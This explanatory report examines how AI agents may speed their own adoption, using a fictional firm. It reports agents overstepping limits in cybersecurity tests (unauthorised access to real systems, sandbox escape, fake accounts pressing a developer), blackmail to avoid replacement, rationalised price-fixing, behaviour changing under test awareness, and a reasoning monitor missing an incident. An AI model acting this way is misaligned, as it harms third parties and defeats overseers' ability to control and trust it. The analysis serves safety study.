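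Most organisations couldn't move this fast. Anthropic doesn't have to buy Claude, negotiate a contract or wait for an outside supplier to fix a fault, and it can use a new model before customers get it. Its engineers know the model's weaknesses unusually well, and most of their work is code, which an agent can read and test. The company also sells Claude to other firms' engineers, so heavy internal use helps it find faults and is good publicity.

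Marlow has almost none of these advantages. Even if its agent were as capable as Claude, the firm would still have to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and suppliers would take weeks to complain about one. Anthropic's six months are better read as an example of how quickly an AI system's role can grow once most of the usual gatekeepers are gone.

AI developers don't always adopt AI quickly, either. In the GitHub study, 10 percent of Google's public projects had agent files, compared with 12 percent of all projects. Google's public code may not reflect its internal practice, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's figures are typical, even among AI developers.

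### When a colleague's AI asks for help

Even people at AI companies resist some uses of AI. At OpenAI, many employees connect ChatGPT to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said people "really don't like" it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help with a task, even if they would happily do the same work for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Brockman's explanation is that people value helping each other and want AI to give them more time together instead of coming between them. There may also be more practical reasons. A colleague who walks over to ask a question has usually decided it is worth the interruption, whereas an agent can send a message with almost no effort from its user. If each of Marlow's nine finance staff had an agent that asked colleagues three questions a day, the office would have to answer 27 a day. A clerk who helps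 a colleague can also expect a favour in return, but she can't expect one from the colleague's agent.

This is only one executive's impression, and it includes no count of how often people refuse. But OpenAI's staff are probably more patient with AI than most people, so an agent that depends on colleagues for unwritten knowledge may get even less help elsewhere. Firms could reduce the problem by making agents ask their questions in batches, or by having the person who wants the answer ask for it.

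Resistance from senior leaders is more deliberate. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions on its own, according to the same report on the British financial survey. These four firms have ample money and technical skill, but have chosen to keep this authority for people. Fewer than a tenth of the surveyed firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. Regulators worry that several trading programs reacting to similar signals could amplify a market swing.

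Employees' resistance could still grow. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. In the experiment by Merritt and colleagues, a two-minute video about displaced workers made managers less willing to adopt AI. Employees, whose knowledge the agents need, might react similarly if they learned what their executives were predicting.

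## Do AI agents widen their own role without being asked?

AI agents sometimes widen their own role without being asked. Companies now sell agents that look for work nobody has given them, and in safety tests agents have exceeded their limits to finish a task. There is much less evidence that any agent seeks a wider role because it values influence for its own sake.

Suppose Marlow's accounts-payable agent turns out to have connected itself to the expenses system, though nobody in the finance office told it to. There are three likely explanations:

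- The supplier designed the agent to take initiative, and it found expense claims it could help with.
- The agent was too eager to finish the month's invoices, and some of them were easier to settle with the expense records.
- The agent values influence itself, and more access gives it more control over what happens at Marlow.

The right response depends on why the agent widened its role. If the supplier built it to do this, the finance director can change a setting. If it was overeager, she can give it clearer limits and expect it to mostly keep to them. If it seeks influence, she can't rely much on its good behaviour while she is watching, or on the reports it writes about itself.

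### How to tell the explanations apart

The director could learn a good deal by running the agent in a copy of Marlow's systems and changing one thing at a time.

| What she changes | Designed to take initiative | Too eager to finish | Values influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off the instruction to look for new work | Stops connecting itself | Carries on | Carries on |
| Makes the expense records useless for the invoices | Connects if it sees other work to do there | Stops connecting itself | Carries on |
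| Says plainly that the expenses system is off limits | Stays out | Mostly stays out, but may find an excuse | Stays out if it expects her to notice |

The best way to tell eagerness from influence-seeking is to make the records the agent could access useless for its task, because an agent that is only overeager would gain nothing from opening them. Telling the agent not to open them is less informative, because an agent that valued influence would have good reason to obey during a test. If it disobeyed, it could lose the access it already had.

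Real cases may not be this clear-cut. A developer who rewards an agent for taking initiative could easily make it overeager as well. An agent that often succeeds by getting more access might also start to seek access it has no use for.

### Agents built to look for work

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in 2025, users had to start every task themselves. Isa Fulford, who worked on it, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that future agents should also do things "without you having to even ask in the first place". ChatGPT Pulse, an early step towards this, sends people updates before they ask, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*.

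OpenAI went much further in September 2026 with Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background. Each has a web browser and a computer in the cloud, and can work with over 4,000 apps through plugins, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In one demonstration, a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. In others, Dots update presentations when plans change and fix software bugs. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also mentions scheduling meetings and arranging travel.

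OpenAI has limited what a Dot can do on its own initiative. When it does background research that nobody requested, it uses tools that can read information but not change it. Users can block particular actions or require approval for them, and the user always handles sensitive tasks such as changing a password.

A Dot could still widen its role a good deal through suggestions alone. For example, a Marlow clerk's Dot might offer to draft her monthly report, then to chase late delivery notes, then to answer suppliers' routine emails. She could sensibly accept each offer, and by spring the Dot could be doing half her job, though neither she nor her director decided that it should.

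It is debatable whether this counts as AI-initiated expansion, because although nobody at Marlow told the Dot to seek more work, OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "built to handle everything", so it is hard to say what would exceed their role. OpenAI also sells businesses a product called Presence, whose agents start with one specific job and get only the knowledge and access it requires. If one of these agents connected itself to the expenses system, the director could more or less rule out that it was designed to do so.

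The supplier's decisions can matter more than anything a Dot suggests. At launch, customers on the Enterprise plan got Dots only if an administrator switched them on. Nine weeks later, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots were now on by default for those customers. OpenAI also didn't count eligible customers' first month of use against their allowances. These are ordinary sales methods, but the product they promote then looks for more work to do.

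### Agents that go too far to finish a task

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their limits come from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

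Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and examined the first three closely in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more work, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, through biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing with a task even when this could do harm).

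Researchers got much of the evidence by restarting a model partway through an incident, editing the information in front of it and checking whether its behaviour changed. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the task had distorted the model's judgment.

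Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model, used for internal research, stopped by itself once it realised that its surroundings were real, but it kept going in most reruns.

This behaviour looks more like overeagerness than an attempt to gain influence. The models stuck to the exercise, and some tried to abandon it. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with each other.

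An overeager agent can still mislead the people overseeing it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Marlow could have the same problem if its agent gave a convincing but wrong explanation of why a payment rule didn't apply to an invoice. Claude Fable 5 similarly found reasons to take part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing it as unethical.

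In nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during that testing the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. This is the closest any of these incidents came to an agent lobbying a gatekeeper. But Mythos 5 was seeking approval for code that served its exercise, and no agent in these incidents campaigned for its own wider use in a firm.

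### What the sandbox tests measured

Anthropic has since built a test around more ordinary work. Agents often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Some instructions add pressure, such as an urgent deadline, but none includes an order to leave the sandbox or permission to use what is outside it.

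The newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. Results published two weeks earlier were based on a broader measure, any use of outside credentials or files, and the rate was 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

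The newest models quite often look for access beyond their role and find it, but they rarely use it. That is a large improvement in a few months, though a firm might reasonably want an agent that doesn't look for such access at all.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when researchers described it, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Many of the original attempts therefore probably came from uncertainty about what was allowed, or from the lack of a reason to hold back.

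Siren can do little to distinguish overeagerness from a desire for influence. What lies outside the sandbox always helps with the task, so an agent with either motive would take it. It would be useful to add scenarios where the outside access is valuable in general but irrelevant to the task. If models took it about as often, overeagerness would be a poor explanation.

### Why influence could be useful to almost any agent

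In theory, an AI agent could seek influence even if nobody designed it to. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularised the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". An agent designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if somebody turns it off first.

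Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose an agent at Marlow can keep its present access, which leads to one possible outcome, or gain wider access, which lets it choose among *n* other outcomes. Suppose also that its goal gives each outcome a value at random, independently and in the same way. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is then equally likely to be the best, so

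chance that wider access is better = *n* / (*n* + 1)

With three outcomes to choose from, wider access is better for 75 percent of possible goals. With nine, it is better for 90 percent.

This assumes that wider access carries no risk, but an agent that takes access without permission may be shut down. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The single outcome is then worth 0.5 on average, and the best of three is worth 0.75. Let *q* be the chance that Marlow notices and shuts the agent down, which is worth 0. Taking the access is then better on average only if 0.75(1 − *q*) is more than 0.5, which means *q* must be less than a third. Good monitoring can therefore make influence not worth seeking, even for an agent that would find it useful.

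The bigger weakness is the assumption about goals. Developers train a model on human writing and then on tasks that people want done, often with rules about how to do them, so its goals aren't chosen at random. An agent whose only aim is to match this month's invoices has little use for influence next year. The argument applies best to agents with lasting goals and a lot of freedom in how to pursue them, and companies are now trying to build agents that can take on responsibilities for months.

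The argument shows only that influence is useful as a means to other goals. An agent might come to value influence for its own sake if training kept rewarding it for getting more access. Nobody has shown that this happens in current models, and it would be hard to detect.

### The evidence for and against influence-seeking

Some of the evidence that AI agents widen their own role comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. Models from several developers worked as an email agent at a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many of them threatened to expose the affair. Some did so even when the company's plans didn't conflict with their assigned goal, so pursuing that goal doesn't fully explain the threats. But holding on to a role isn't quite the same as widening it. The researchers also designed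 the situation to leave few other options, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

Mythos 5's answers about its incident are a weaker hint. It was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see what it said. This behaviour would fit an agent protecting its position, but also one that had learned to give observers reassuring answers.

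The pro-AI bias in models' advice isn't good evidence for or against the idea that AI agents widen their own role without being asked. A model trying to increase its own influence would have reason to recommend its maker's products rather than AI jobs and degrees in general.

Most of the evidence that AI agents don't widen their own role comes from developers monitoring their own models. In a document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that overreaching actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored and were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. It also reports finding no long-term deception. Even a rate this low can mean many cases at large volumes, since 0.01 percent of ten million outputs is a thousand. The purpose of these actions is more informative than their rate, provided the monitoring could detect a longer-term aim.

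Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Its case has four parts: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the covered models' training, and tests of those models. Anthropic rates each part on its own as making the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they don't share a weakness, such as models behaving differently when they detect a test. The report lists that possibility among its limitations.

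AI agents could widen their own role without being asked. In audits that examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2, a judge model classified 43 percent of transcripts as ones where awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

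Suspecting a test could change a model's behaviour in either direction. The model may behave better than usual, which would make the results too reassuring. But Mythos 5 used the idea that nothing was real as a reason to go ahead. When Anthropic rebuilt that incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

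So far, overeagerness alone explains the documented cases well. That is a reason to think influence-seeking is uncommon in current agents, but the tests aren't yet good enough to rule it out.

### What developers tell their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules on this. In its constitution, published in January 2026 to set out how Claude should think and behave, Anthropic tells the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways or take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. The second rule is close to the test of whether Marlow's director would have recognised a step as part of her instruction. Anthropic also asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", in a line quoted by cheema.

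OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is more specific about resources. The late 2025 version says a model may pursue only the goals its instructions imply, and it rules out self-preservation and gathering computing power, data or credentials as aims in themselves. It also tells agents to work within an agreed scope and to check with people before going beyond it.

Under either document, Marlow's agent would be wrong to raise its own payment limit. It could probably still use its weekly report to propose releasing payments under £500, because neither company forbids honest suggestions. That seems right for one suggestion, but it is less clear what the rules imply for an agent that makes a good case for a slightly wider role every week and whose director agrees every time.

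Written rules also don't guarantee compliance. Mythos 5 shows how a model can break a rule while reasoning that the rule doesn't apply. An agent that sincerely misjudges what its director would prohibit won't think to ask her.

### Losing influence when no AI seeks it

People might lose control even if AI systems obeyed them perfectly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Krueger (quoted earlier on AI that deploys itself) and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence through ordinary competition, without any AI system seeking power.

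Their argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no formal say. If AI does more of the work, institutions depend on people less, and those that keep people in slow or expensive roles lose out to those that don't. When people lose influence in one area, they can then lose it in another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI could use that money to lobby for laws that suit them.

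At Marlow, this might begin when a rival pump-maker cuts its prices after letting agents release its payments. Marlow does the same to keep up. Over a few years, the clerks who knew how to run the payments by hand leave, and nobody replaces them. The director can still switch the agent off, but that authority has become much harder to use because the foundries would then go unpaid. All of this can happen without any agent breaking a rule or asking for anything.

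One reply is that people don't need to be economically useful to have influence. Most pensioners don't work, but they vote, own property and have legal rights, and governments try hard not to upset them. If people still own the companies and AI systems follow their instructions, people could also use those systems to notice the problem early and organise against it. Competition also doesn't always force firms to delegate decisions to AI. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs compete fiercely, but neither lets AI make trading decisions on its own.

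Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property rights depend on courts, legislatures and public debate, which AI could also come to dominate. Pensioners also benefit from living among workers who expect to retire and want the same protection. The reply is therefore stronger for the next few years, while firms still employ people who can do the work and governments still depend on their taxes, than for a future when neither is true.

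## How much time could self-driven adoption save?

Self-driven adoption might save a single firm about a fifth of the time it needs to adopt AI if AI agents speed up only integration, and more than half if they also speed up approvals and the redesign of work. It could save several years across an economy. Nobody has measured these savings, so the figures come from two small models with illustrative inputs.

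### Adding up the stages

Suppose Marlow Pumps would need 24 months to adopt its accounts-payable agent if people did all the work. The stages run one after another, with approvals taking 5 months, integration 6, redesigning the clerks' work and training them 9, and confirmation 4.

| Months | Approvals | Integration | Redesign and training | Confirmation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 24 |
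| Integration ten times faster | 5 | 0.6 | 9 | 4 | 18.6 |
| Redesign twice as fast as well | 5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4 | 14.1 |
| Approvals ten times faster as well | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4 | 9.6 |

Making integration ten times faster is plausible for the coding but optimistic for finding the data and getting credentials. Making approvals ten times faster is even more optimistic. If automation cut Marlow's approval time by only 35 percent, as it did for code review at Meta, the total would be a little over 12 months instead of 9.6. Doubling the speed of redesign saves 4.5 months, the same as making approvals ten times faster, because redesign takes longer to begin with.

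Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computer's work helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. Let *T* be the total time, *p* the share of it that one stage takes, and *s* the number of times faster that stage becomes. The other stages still take (1 − *p*)*T*, and the faster stage takes *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up *S*:

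*S* = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

For integration, *p* is 6/24, or 0.25. With *s* at 10, *S* is 1/0.775, or about 1.29, which cuts the 24 months to about 18.6. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Even instant integration would leave Marlow with 18 months of other work. An agent that integrated systems a hundred times faster than people would save only about 16 days more than one that was ten times faster.

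Confirmation stays at 4 months throughout because even an agent that analyses the evidence quickly can't make it arrive sooner. Marlow's finance director may need a full quarter's accounts, and enough time for suppliers to complain about wrong payments, before she knows whether the agent is worth keeping. By the last row, confirmation makes up more than 40 percent of the total.

In a well-known objection to Amdahl's law, John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get a faster computer tend to take on bigger problems. Marlow might likewise use easier integration to connect all six of its business systems instead of just the ledger and the warehouse. The project could then take nearly as long as before, and the agent's contribution would be wider use.

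### Overlaps, incidents and skipped steps

Some stages can run at the same time. If Marlow redesigns the clerks' work while engineers build the connector, only the longer of those two stages counts towards the total, which falls to 18 months (5 + 9 + 4) without anyone working faster. An agent that speeds up integration then saves no time, because everyone is still waiting for the redesign. If the redesign took only 4.5 months, integration would hold up the project instead, and the agent would cut the total from 15 months to 13.5.

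Fast integration can also make it easier to overlap stages. If a connector takes less than three weeks to build, it is reasonable to build it in a test environment before anyone has approved the purchase. The security reviewer could then examine working software instead of a plan, and Marlow would lose little if she rejected it.

The stages of real projects are also rarely separate, because work goes back and forth between them. Suppose the clerks spend 3 of their 9 months of redesign and training waiting for changes to the connector. An agent that makes those changes ten times faster saves another 2.7 months, which reduces the total from 18.6 months to 15.9. Eighteen months is therefore the minimum only if the stages are separate.

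Approvals could also take longer. If an agent at another manufacturer paid a large sum to a fraudster, insurers might demand checks that doubled Marlow's approval time to 10 months. With fast integration and redesign, the project would then take 19.1 months instead of 14.1, and the five extra months would exceed the time saved by faster redesign.

Marlow's own haste could cause an incident too. Suppose one would cost the firm 9 months of investigation, review and retraining. Approving the agent in half a month instead of five saves 4.5 months. If the quick approval raises the chance of an incident by *q*, the expected saving is

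4.5 − 9*q* months

The saving disappears only if *q* reaches 50 percentage points, and at 10 points it is still 3.6 months. Quick approval is therefore often worth the risk if only time matters, which is a reason to expect firms to choose it. But the calculation leaves out the stolen money and any longer approvals that the incident causes at other firms.

Competition might push Marlow to skip confirmation, which would cut the time from 9.6 months to 5.6. Those four months would have been saved because of pressure from a rival's low prices, rather than anything the agent did. Marlow might also lose some of that time later, for example if the connector had been counting repeated deliveries twice and nobody had checked.

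The 24 months leave out any time that Marlow spends waiting for a better product. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from a venture capital firm, models a company that can install AI now, run a pilot or wait. Installing now brings immediate benefits, but the system captures only a fraction *ρ* of later improvements in AI. In the simplest case, where the company learns nothing from using the system, expecting faster progress strengthens the case for waiting over installing whenever the probability that installing later will pay off is greater than *ρ*. Suppose Marlow thinks that installing an agent next year is 80 percent likely to pay off, but that an agent installed today would capture only 30 percent of the coming improvement. News that AI is improving faster is then a reason to wait, or to run a pilot if Marlow would learn enough from it to cover the cost.

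Agents could weaken this reason for waiting. If an agent can rebuild its own connectors whenever a new model comes out, the installed system gets more of the benefit of each improvement, so *ρ* rises. Tewari leaves out competition between firms, which would probably also make waiting less attractive.

### When existing use speeds up later use

Agents already at work could also shorten the process at firms that haven't started, for example by leaving behind connectors and written procedures that other firms can reuse. A small change to the usual equation for diffusion shows how much this might matter. The usual equation, called logistic, is

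d*A*/d*t* = *rA*(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the share of firms that have adopted, from 0 to 1, *t* is time in years, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast the share is growing. The constant *r* sets the pace. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to copy, and slow at the end because few firms are left to adopt. This is the equation behind Griliches's curve for hybrid corn, with *r* in place of his *b* and a final level of 100 percent. If *r* is 0.5, roughly the pace of AI use in recent Census surveys, adoption takes ln(81)/0.5, or about 8.8 years, to go from 10 to 90 percent.

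Now suppose that existing use makes each later adoption faster:

d*A*/d*t* = *r*(1 + 2*A*)*A*(1 − *A*)

The logistic equation already allows for firms copying each other. The new factor, 1 + 2*A*, stands for the extra help that agents provide. It doubles the pace of adoption when half of firms have adopted, and nearly triples it towards the end. With this factor, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.7 years.

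The 2 is a guess. Replacing it with *k*, the strength of the feedback, and solving the equation gives the time to go from a share *A*₁ to a share *A*₂:

time = (1/*r*) × [ln(*A*₂/*A*₁) + (1/(1 + *k*)) ln((1 − *A*₁)/(1 − *A*₂)) − (*k*/(1 + *k*)) ln((1 + *kA*₂)/(1 + *kA*₁))]

| Strength of feedback, *k* | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
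| 2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Incidents can also slow adoption. If a scandal halved *r* for two years in the middle of the climb, adoption would make only one year's progress in that time and would run a year late from then on. With *k* at 2, going from 10 to 90 percent would then take 5.7 years. If wary approvers halved *r* permanently, it would take about 9.5 years, which is longer than with no feedback and no scandal.

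### Why early data reveal so little

Feedback barely changes the early part of the curve. With *k* at 2, adoption rises from 1 to 10 percent in 4.5 years instead of 4.8, a difference that survey error could easily hide.

Suppose a forecaster watches that climb take 4.5 years without knowing about the feedback. She fits the ordinary logistic equation, which matches the early data well, and gets an *r* of about 0.54. She then predicts that going from 10 to 90 percent will take another 8.2 years, but it will take only 4.7.

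She could also plot the logarithm of the odds of adoption, ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)). In the ordinary model this rises by the same amount, *r*, every year, so the plot is a straight line. With feedback it rises at a rate of *r*(1 + 2*A*), which is 0.51 a year when adoption is 1 percent, 0.6 at 10 percent and 1.0 at 50 percent. The line therefore bends upwards, but only slightly at first.

About a quarter of American firms already use AI, which should be enough for the bend in the adoption curve to be visible, but most of them use it lightly. Agents that do a large part of the work, and could therefore help with further adoption, are probably still early in their own adoption curve.

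A visible bend wouldn't show that agents had caused it, either. Better models, lower prices or competition could have the same effect. Competition would also make the pace rise with *A*, since a firm has more reason to hurry when more of its rivals have adopted.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, run into a similar problem with a different equation, in which people use an agent less out of curiosity and more for real work over time. The rates of decline and growth are hard to estimate separately from early data alone. They fit their curves to largely synthetic data, so the results are weak evidence about real adoption, but the difficulty comes from the mathematics and would affect real data too.

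### Whether published models include this feedback

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that few studies formally model how AI in particular spreads. The better-known models of AI automation focus on how fast AI improves and leave out the work that agents might do on their own adoption.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. The median across 10,000 simulations is about 3 years. In the model, AI's abilities depend on "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As AI automates more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms and raises economic output, which pays for larger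 training runs. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years if only people do the research and about 5 if AI helps.

The feedback in Davidson's model is from AI to better AI. Sarma and colleagues cite the model for the idea that partial automation speeds up later adoption, but Davidson lists among its limitations that it assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. The model therefore can't show that lag getting shorter. Davidson says in the text that better AI may reduce the real lag, but the equations don't include this effect.

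Some of the lag is built into Davidson's definition of "readily". Davidson counts a task only if adopting AI for it would be profitable and organisations could finish the engineering and workflow changes within a year by making them a priority. Suppose Marlow's 6 months of integration and 9 of redesign are already the fastest it could manage. The total is 15 months, so the agent can't readily do the task. If the agent cuts integration to 0.6 months, the total falls to 9.6 months and the task counts. Self-driven adoption could therefore bring forward the date when AI passes Davidson's 20 percent mark, even if the AI were no better at the tasks themselves.

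Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* also distinguishes the growth of AI's abilities from the growth of its impact, and notes that impact will grow faster if delays are shorter for more advanced systems. The stage model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose AI that can do 20 percent of tasks takes 24 months to come into use, and AI that can do all tasks arrives three years later but takes only 9.6 months. Their effects on the economy are then 1.8 years apart instead of 3. If the weaker system took long enough to come into use, both effects could arrive at the same time.

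Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, also links the share of tasks that AI can do to effective compute. If full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the point where automation takes off, the first hundredfold increase makes half of the remaining tasks automatable. A planner in the model then uses AI wherever the benefits exceed the costs. The planner faces rising costs when adding computers or other capital quickly, but doesn't have to wait for a security review or retrain a finance office. *GATE* includes feedback, since higher output allows more investment in AI, but none of its feedback makes adoption easier.

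An optional part of *GATE* reproduces the forecaster's problem. The planner doesn't know how far automation will go and considers several possible curves. The curves are identical at first, but some later flatten out below full automation, and the planner can't tell them apart until then.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) does treat adoption as self-reinforcing, through people's skills. Workers who rely on AI get less practice, so their own skills weaken and using AI becomes more attractive. In the model, AI use can settle at either a low or a widespread level, and widespread use can become locked in. If Marlow's clerks forgot how to match invoices by hand, this effect would speed up adoption even if the agent never wrote a connector or a board paper.

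Other models include a delay but fix its length in advance. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country that imports AI closes the gap with the best technology at a rate that depends on a constant and on the country's openness to trade or ability to absorb new technology. The rate doesn't depend on how much AI the country already uses.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses the ordinary logistic equation to compare two fixed speeds of adoption. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes 14.6 years at the slower speed and 4.4 years at the faster one. Automation eventually displaces the same number of workers at both speeds. But retraining programmes can handle only so many people a year, so faster adoption creates longer queues, and more people give up. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. With that retraining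 capacity, the faster path is worthwhile only if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent, counting the value of people's time outside work.

Feedback would make the queues worse because it concentrates adoption in a few years. In the illustrative model with *k* at 2, adoption growth peaks at 26 percentage points a year, compared with 12.5 without feedback. If AI eventually automates 35 percent of work, as Levy Yeyati assumes, the peak flow of displaced workers would rise from about 4.4 to 9.2 percent of the workforce a year. Retraining programmes in the paper's main scenario can handle at most 2.6 percent. Queues don't slow adoption in Levy Yeyati's model, but they might in practice, since a firm that can't find people trained to work with agents may have to delay its redesign.

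## What oversight should govern an AI system's expansion of its own role?

Whenever an AI system's role grows, a person should approve the change using some evidence that the system didn't produce, and the new permission should lapse unless somebody renews it. Few existing rules require this. Most apply when a firm first introduces a system or deliberately changes its purpose, so they can miss a role that grows a little at a time.

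### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

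These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A system already in service when the rules start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A higher payment limit or an extra login may well not count as a design change.

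Marlow's accounts-payable agent wouldn't be high-risk, because paying invoices isn't on the list. But it could gradually become high-risk, because the list includes systems that allocate tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour. If Marlow had an office in France, and the agent there began sending difficult invoices to whichever clerk made the fewest mistakes, the firm might have a high-risk system that nobody had decided to install.

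AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* is the part of the Act that comes closest to covering this. A deployer takes on the duties of a provider (the Act's term for a system's developer or seller) if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes an ordinary system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A provider's duties are much heavier and include a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

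Article 25 of the AI Act works best when somebody decides to change a system's purpose. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department uses it to summarise CVs, and then some staff there use it to compare candidates. It is unclear at what point, if any, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system. Agents make this harder because they may start doing high-risk work that no one deployed them for. Schnurr considers the article "not well-suited" to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

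Part of the problem is that a general-purpose assistant has no starting point to compare with. A high-risk system has its first conformity assessment, which records what the provider expected it to do. Even with this record, small changes can matter a great deal. In another of Schnurr's examples, a personnel department uses the supplier's settings to lower the cut-off for its shortlist, which changes the system's risks without changing the code. In a hospital, an update to one system's risk scores could affect when a second system raises an alarm, even though nobody has altered the second system.

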